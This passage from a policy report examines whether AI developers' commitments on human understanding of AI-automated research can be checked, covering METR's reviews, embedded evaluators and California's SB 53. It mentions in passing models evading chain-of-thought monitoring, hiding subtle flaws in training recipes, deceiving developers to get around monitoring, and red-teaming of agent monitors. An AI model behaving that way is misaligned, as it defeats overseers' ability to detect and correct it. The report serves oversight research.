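| Not as worded | Meta: investigate how people might lose the ability to understand AI decisions | No defined result | None | Nobody | Meta | Nothing specified |
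| Not as worded | xAI: rely on "scalable model oversight" | Undefined | None | Nobody | xAI | Nothing specified |

The commitments that anyone can check are about publishing documents. Nearly all the commitments most closely related to human understanding are at the bottom of the table, where a company could completely fail to achieve the goal without breaking its commitment.

Both of the commitments that the public can check are Anthropic's, because it sets dates. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), its second on 14 August, so it has kept to its schedule so far.

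Outsiders can partly check some commitments. When Meta releases a frontier model, anyone can see whether it has published the safety testing report it promised. But Meta only has to disclose *known* training changes there that make the model harder to interpret, and an outsider can't see what Meta knew.

Inside access is also possible in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. But they took part by choice, and an outsider who needs a company's permission can't check a promise the company doesn't want checked.

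### "Eyes on everything" in January

Of the five questions, "eyes on everything" has the clearest deadline, 1 January 2027. If Anthropic misses the deadline, it must say so in its next Risk Report, due by mid-February. By then the public should at least know whether Anthropic claims to have met the goal.

Anthropic describes its goal as an environment that is "intensively monitored and comprehensively understood", which makes it hard to say what would show that the goal had not been met.

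An outsider with access could test the central records that the goal calls for. Training runs and experiments use computing power, and the systems that allocate it keep their own logs. An evaluator could pick 50 jobs at random from those logs and look for each in the central records. If eight were missing, the records wouldn't be comprehensive, unless Anthropic could show that those eight weren't critical. For the test to work, Anthropic would have to define "critical" before the evaluator drew the sample.

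An outsider can also test the monitoring by misbehaving on purpose. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, had also revealed new vulnerabilities. These exercises test whether a monitor notices misbehaviour, which is a good part of what "intensively monitored" should mean.

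Anthropic doesn't say who must understand the environment for it to be "comprehensively understood", how well they must understand it, or how anyone would find out. In January, it could have perfect records and an excellent monitor but nobody who could explain why the previous week's change to the training recipe saved 2%. Anthropic could still justifiably say it had met the goal, and an evaluator who disagreed would have no text to cite.

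The simplest fix would be to replace the phrase with a task. For example, Anthropic could say that, for any change made to a large training run in the previous month, a named employee can find the records within an hour and explain the change. An evaluator could test this on a few changes in an afternoon.

### When outside review is mandatory

Outsiders can check much of the table only if they see unpublished evidence. Anthropic has the most detailed public rules for this. They require it to seek an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions.

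Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The second condition is easier to meet because the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted. The trust can also request a review when neither condition holds, though Anthropic may then keep the review private. The trust had not used this power for the August report when thezvi's commentary on that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so next time.

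Under the first condition, Anthropic's duty to get an outside opinion begins only after it has judged whether a model has crossed the threshold. An outside opinion would be most useful before that judgement, which is among the hardest in a Risk Report and one in which Anthropic has a lot at stake.

When a review is mandatory, its terms are good. Reviewers must know how tests of AI can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust must also approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how to reduce the risk. They also say whether the public redactions are justified. They can't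 reveal confidential details, such as a model's size or cost, but are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's procedures about once a year would presumably check whether Anthropic published its reports on time. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the firm's findings, so the public may learn less from this review than from checking the reports' dates on Anthropic's website.

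### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic has sought more outside review than its rules require. It asked METR to assess the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report's evidence was not enough to establish it.

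Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was nearly zero. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though a 45% chance is not a very low risk.

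Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. METR pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out a dangerous capability.

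One of the five participants never directly answered the question. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR considered the report's claim inaccurate. It learned of the missing answer only through its correspondence with Anthropic, so someone with only the public report couldn't have caught the error.

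METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only set the direction, and that this could still speed up progress enormously. In that situation, people could also keep control of research while understanding very little of it.

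METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, when it agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had also been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. There won't be such a public record for a model that a company uses only for its own research. With such a model, METR would have had to rely much more on what Anthropic gave it.

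Anthropic's response was limited, as far as the review shows. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and to add that the improvements to tools were "modest", so it wrote a second version of its review that anticipated these changes. It advised readers to rely on the original version (METR, 2026). The corrections would fix the description of the survey but not its design. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking more direct signs of acceleration, such as how quickly training algorithms become more efficient.

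The review took about nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. It kept the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report and is based solely on its internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. Still, a reader of a published review can't tell whether others went unpublished.

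### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's August report shows why it matters who judges whether a threshold has been met. The company's research threshold depends largely on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and the public version of the report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

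Estimates this rough make it hard to defend treating 1.97 and 2 as different findings. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own index of capabilities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The data fit a speed-up well below the threshold or well above it, so whether the threshold has been passed depends on who interprets them.

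METR published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further about the current situation, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic doesn't have to agree with her, but if it did, outside review would become mandatory for any heavily redacted report on those models.

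The public can't easily settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently had they seen it.

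Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

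His argument about the roadmap is serious, and it applies especially to human understanding, because competitors would want to read a clear explanation of why a training recipe works. So the public will probably never see the best evidence that a company understands its own research. Checks on understanding will have to rely on outsiders who can see the explanation and report only whether it was good enough.

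### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Altman pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

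The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

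Ten days later, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can demand redactions within narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

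The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. An evaluator who doesn't know a model's architecture may be unable to judge an engineer's explanation of a change to it.

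Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is at that level while it reviews the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons. The first evaluator Anthropic announced was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though Faculty may still do good technical work.

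OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on what each assessment needs, these evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. That seems right, since an assessor with a fixed list of materials has to ask for more to follow up an unexpected lead that an employee could pursue directly.

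What Apollo can report depends on the details of its terms with OpenAI. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether the models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that nobody on the team knew why a training recipe worked. This would be very informative, but Apollo might be unable to establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had refused and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

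Anthropic's pledge now includes good answers to two of the five questions: who sees the evidence and who judges it. Neither company has said what will happen if an evaluator reports that the company's staff don't understand their research.

Anthropic has also promised to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators. The proposal is supposed to cover who pays evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The Roadmap still listed it as due in late November. Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes it on time. The promise doesn't require the proposal to explain how evaluators should test what a company's staff understand, but including this would make it more useful on the subject of this report.

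### A commitment that an outsider could check

A developer could make a checkable promise about human understanding without waiting for better science. It might read: "Each month, an outside evaluator will randomly select 50 AI-written changes to our training code, data or recipes. The person responsible for each change will explain it to the evaluator, without AI help and at short notice. We will publish the number of failures. No change that fails will enter a large training run until someone can explain it."

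This is a monthly version of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, applied to individual changes. All five questions have answers. The observable fact is a failed explanation, results come every month, the evaluator sees and judges the evidence, and a change whose explanation fails has to wait.

A random sample of 50 changes is large enough to be useful. If 6% of all the month's changes would fail, the chance that all 50 in the sample would pass is 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. So if the evaluator finds no failures, the public can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 6%. One failure would raise that limit to about 9%, and two to about 12%.

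A company shouldn't promise a perfect score. Even if only 2% of its changes would fail, it would have at least one failure in nearly two months out of three. A better rule would be to start a wider review after three failures in a month. This would trigger a review in about 8% of months for a company with a 2% failure rate, and in about 89% of months for one with a 10% failure rate.

The time required would depend on how deeply the evaluator looked. If each change took an hour of the responsible person's time and four hours of the evaluator's, checking 50 changes a month would take 50 hours of company staff time and 200 hours of evaluator time, a little more than one full-time person. Bodkin and colleagues' estimates for auditing whole projects are much higher. At their rate, 50 audits a month would take about 340 hours of staff time and the work of some 14 auditors. Most single changes are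 far smaller than a project, so the time needed is probably nearer the lower estimate. The delays might be a greater burden than the interviews, because a change that fails could be one the company wants to use immediately.

A company could also game the promise in several ways:

- **It could dilute the sample.** Agents make many trivial edits, and a random draw would consist mostly of these. The evaluator could take half the sample from changes intended for the largest training runs, but 25 clean results would only put the failure rate for those changes below about 11%.
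- **It could hide changes.** Staff might label an agent's work as human, or bundle 30 edits into one change and explain the main one. The evaluator would need to draw from the code and training records directly, and not from a list that the company prepared.
- **It could rehearse.** With a day's notice, an agent could teach the responsible person a convincing explanation. An hour's notice would make this harder, though a fast learner might still manage it.
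- **It could choose a lenient evaluator.** If the evaluator missed half of the bad explanations, a clean sample would only show a failure rate below about 12%.

Even if nobody cheats, a sample can miss problems. If a company's agents made 20,000 changes in a month, a sample could contain no unexplained changes even if nobody could explain more than 1,000 of the full set, and one of those might be the change that matters. A person can also give a clear, confident explanation that is wrong. In the recipe example, the researcher might sincerely say that the model learns better when the mathematical texts come last. The evaluator would have to know enough to ask whether any of those texts overlapped with the test.

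## Do laws and joint pledges make the commitments binding?

A law can make a voluntary promise enforceable by requiring the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. California has had such a law since 1 January 2026. If a company promised in its framework that its staff would understand the research its AI systems do, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. OpenAI and Google have made no such promise in their frameworks, and none appears in Anthropic's public summaries of its framework.

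### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

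The law requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but leaves most of the content to the company. A company could comply with modest rules, but it must then follow them. If it wrote in its framework that a named employee would explain each recipe change before a large training run, it would be legally required to do so.

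SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt the company more than the penalty.

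### Research inside the company

Two of the ten subjects concern internal use. A company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send a summary of any assessment of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't see these summaries. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish the assessments, according to the same legislative analysis. The law requires a public report when a company releases a new frontier model, but not when only the company's staff use the model.

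The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the law covers. It requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A training recipe whose 2% saving turned out not to be real would fall far short of this definition. A company could reasonably argue that understanding its research helps it prevent a loss of control, and could include a rule about understanding for that reason, but the law doesn't require one.

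Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include cases where, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company that can't follow its agents' work might never discover such an incident, in which case the 15 days would never start.

An employee may be the Attorney General's best source of information about internal research. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. But an employee who reported that nobody could explain a new training recipe would be reporting a violation only if the company had promised an explanation in its framework.

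### Which document the law covers

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said would "remain our voluntary safety policy" when it announced the framework. On a transparency page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists its thresholds for automated research under the voluntary policy. Its summary of the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The rules on sabotage and loss of control could apply to research agents, but they cover what an agent might do rather than whether people understand its results.

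The promises closest to human understanding appear in documents separate from the compliance framework: "eyes on everything" is in the Roadmap, and the request for legible work is in Claude's constitution. Unless the framework repeats them, Anthropic could drop either without breaking its duty to follow the framework. It had already rewritten its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, removing the affirmative case and the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained those changes publicly, but the law requires it to justify only changes to the compliance framework.

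The ban on false statements is broader. Suppose Anthropic announced in January that it had complete records of its critical development work, knowing several large training runs were missing from them. The Attorney General could argue that this was a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, even if the announcement was a blog post. A claim that the company's environment was "comprehensively understood" would be harder to challenge, because Anthropic hasn't said what that means.

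OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for both California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It covers models released outside the company and "in some cases" models used inside it, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

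OpenAI includes self-improvement among the possible causes of losing control and describes three tiers of capability. At the second tier, a model can evade chain-of-thought monitoring and insert subtle flaws that survive expert review, so it could hide a flaw in a training recipe from a researcher who had read the code carefully. At the third, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI applies safeguards until it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that would change its judgment. This requires OpenAI to justify using the model, but not to explain the research the model produces.

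The governance framework doesn't repeat OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. It says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which might give the Attorney General an argument for enforcing the promise. OpenAI could reply that it named only one of them as its framework under the law.

Google appears to have kept everything in one document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a piece by a GovAI team member, tentatively welcomes this and describes the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI as unnecessary. Google DeepMind doesn't say in the framework whether it is the company's document for SB 53. If it is, the company has a legal duty to approve a safety case before using a model past its research thresholds to automate AI research. That would be the most specific enforceable rule on automated research at any of the three companies, although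 a safety case can succeed without anyone explaining the agent's results.

The table shows how the duty to comply probably applies to the main promises.

| Promise | Where it appears | Does California's duty to comply cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "eyes on everything" | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Not unless the compliance framework repeats it |
| Anthropic: publish Risk Reports every three to six months | Responsible Scaling Policy | Not unless the compliance framework repeats it |
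| Anthropic: have Claude keep its work legible | Claude's constitution | Not unless the compliance framework repeats it |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Preparedness Framework | Unclear |
| OpenAI: record why a model's remaining risk is acceptable | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, for the models it covers |
| OpenAI: find ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop | Pachocki's essay | No |
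| Google DeepMind: approve a safety case before high-risk research use | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, if this is its framework under the law |

### An early dispute

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without keeping its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required additional safeguards only for models with a kind of autonomy that its tests hadn't found in this one, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

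The accusation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law, but the reply shows how a company could defend itself. If a rule can be read two ways, the company can say it followed the more lenient reading. A promise that staff will "understand" AI research would be especially open to this defence, more so than a promise that they will explain it to an outside evaluator without AI help.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

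New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on developers publishing their safety protocols. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. Audits could help a good deal with internal research, because auditors would see evidence that the public can't. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its published framework could report a missing safety case and still have no reason to ask whether anyone understood the research.

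Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the European code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is relevant to automated research mainly through the risk of losing control. For models subject to the Act, OpenAI says it will update its risk report as appropriate if the way it integrates a model into its own systems materially increases the risk. Giving a model much more of the company's research to do might qualify. OpenAI also says it will write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds it hasn't followed the code. None of these commitments requires a researcher to be able to explain an agent's results.

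Federal law could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government has stated a goal of replacing differing state rules with a national framework. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only with a rigorous system at least as strong as the measures Anthropic proposes on catastrophic risk.

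### What companies have pledged together

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, committed to developing and publishing frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. The commitments didn't address human understanding of automated research, and no one could penalise a company for ignoring them. At least four of the 16 are missing from METR's list of developers with frameworks, which has twelve names. Still, the pledge helped establish a practice that California later made compulsory for the largest developers.

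The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force either. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". It covers internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor could test whether researchers can explain their agents' work, but neither measure requires such a test.

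Anthropic may publish a stronger proposal to governments by 15 January 2027. Its existing proposals focus on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems, but this one would address the pace of AI development. A limit on speed could give researchers time to work out why their agents' results hold. They would be more likely to use the time that way if the limit required it, for example by allowing a company to start its next large training run only after its staff had explained the main changes to the training recipe.

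### Does enforcement lead developers to promise less?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for having an unambitious one, which gives lawyers a reason to leave out any promise the company might fail to keep. Suppose a company promised that its staff could explain every AI-written change to its training code, and in one month they couldn't explain 100 of them. If a court treated each failure as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $100 million, while a competitor that had made no such promise would owe nothing.

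The behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with this, since both keep their legal obligations in one document and their more ambitious aims in another. A more favourable explanation is that a company can experiment more freely with new safeguards if a failed experiment isn't illegal. A company can also use a modest legal document to be honest about constraints, which GovAI values.

The case for enforcement is that voluntary promises tend to weaken just when they become hard to keep. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that this is predictable when companies write their own rules and judge their own performance, even if the people involved aren't negligent. Anthropic's history partly supports this. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned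 one of its earliest promises, about a level of safeguards called ASL-4. Anthropic's page of past versions didn't highlight the change, though a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from abandoning transparency practices "quietly" as competition intensified. Under the law, a company can still remove a promise from its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement would have made the ASL-4 change easier to notice, but might not have prevented it.

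Enforcement discourages some promises more than others. Guaranteeing that people understand all of an AI's research would be reckless, since nobody yet knows how to ensure it. Promising a procedure is much safer. If a company's framework said that an outside evaluator would interview employees every month, the company would risk a penalty for skipping the interviews or misreporting the results, but not for an employee's poor explanation. For SB 53 to clearly cover the interviews, the company would have to present them as part of managing catastrophic risk, which is easy to justify if AI agents are building its next model.

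One company's decision to interview its researchers could eventually affect the others. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 already requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If several companies began holding these interviews and the practice became standard, the rest would have to say publicly how they approached it, even if they chose not to do it.
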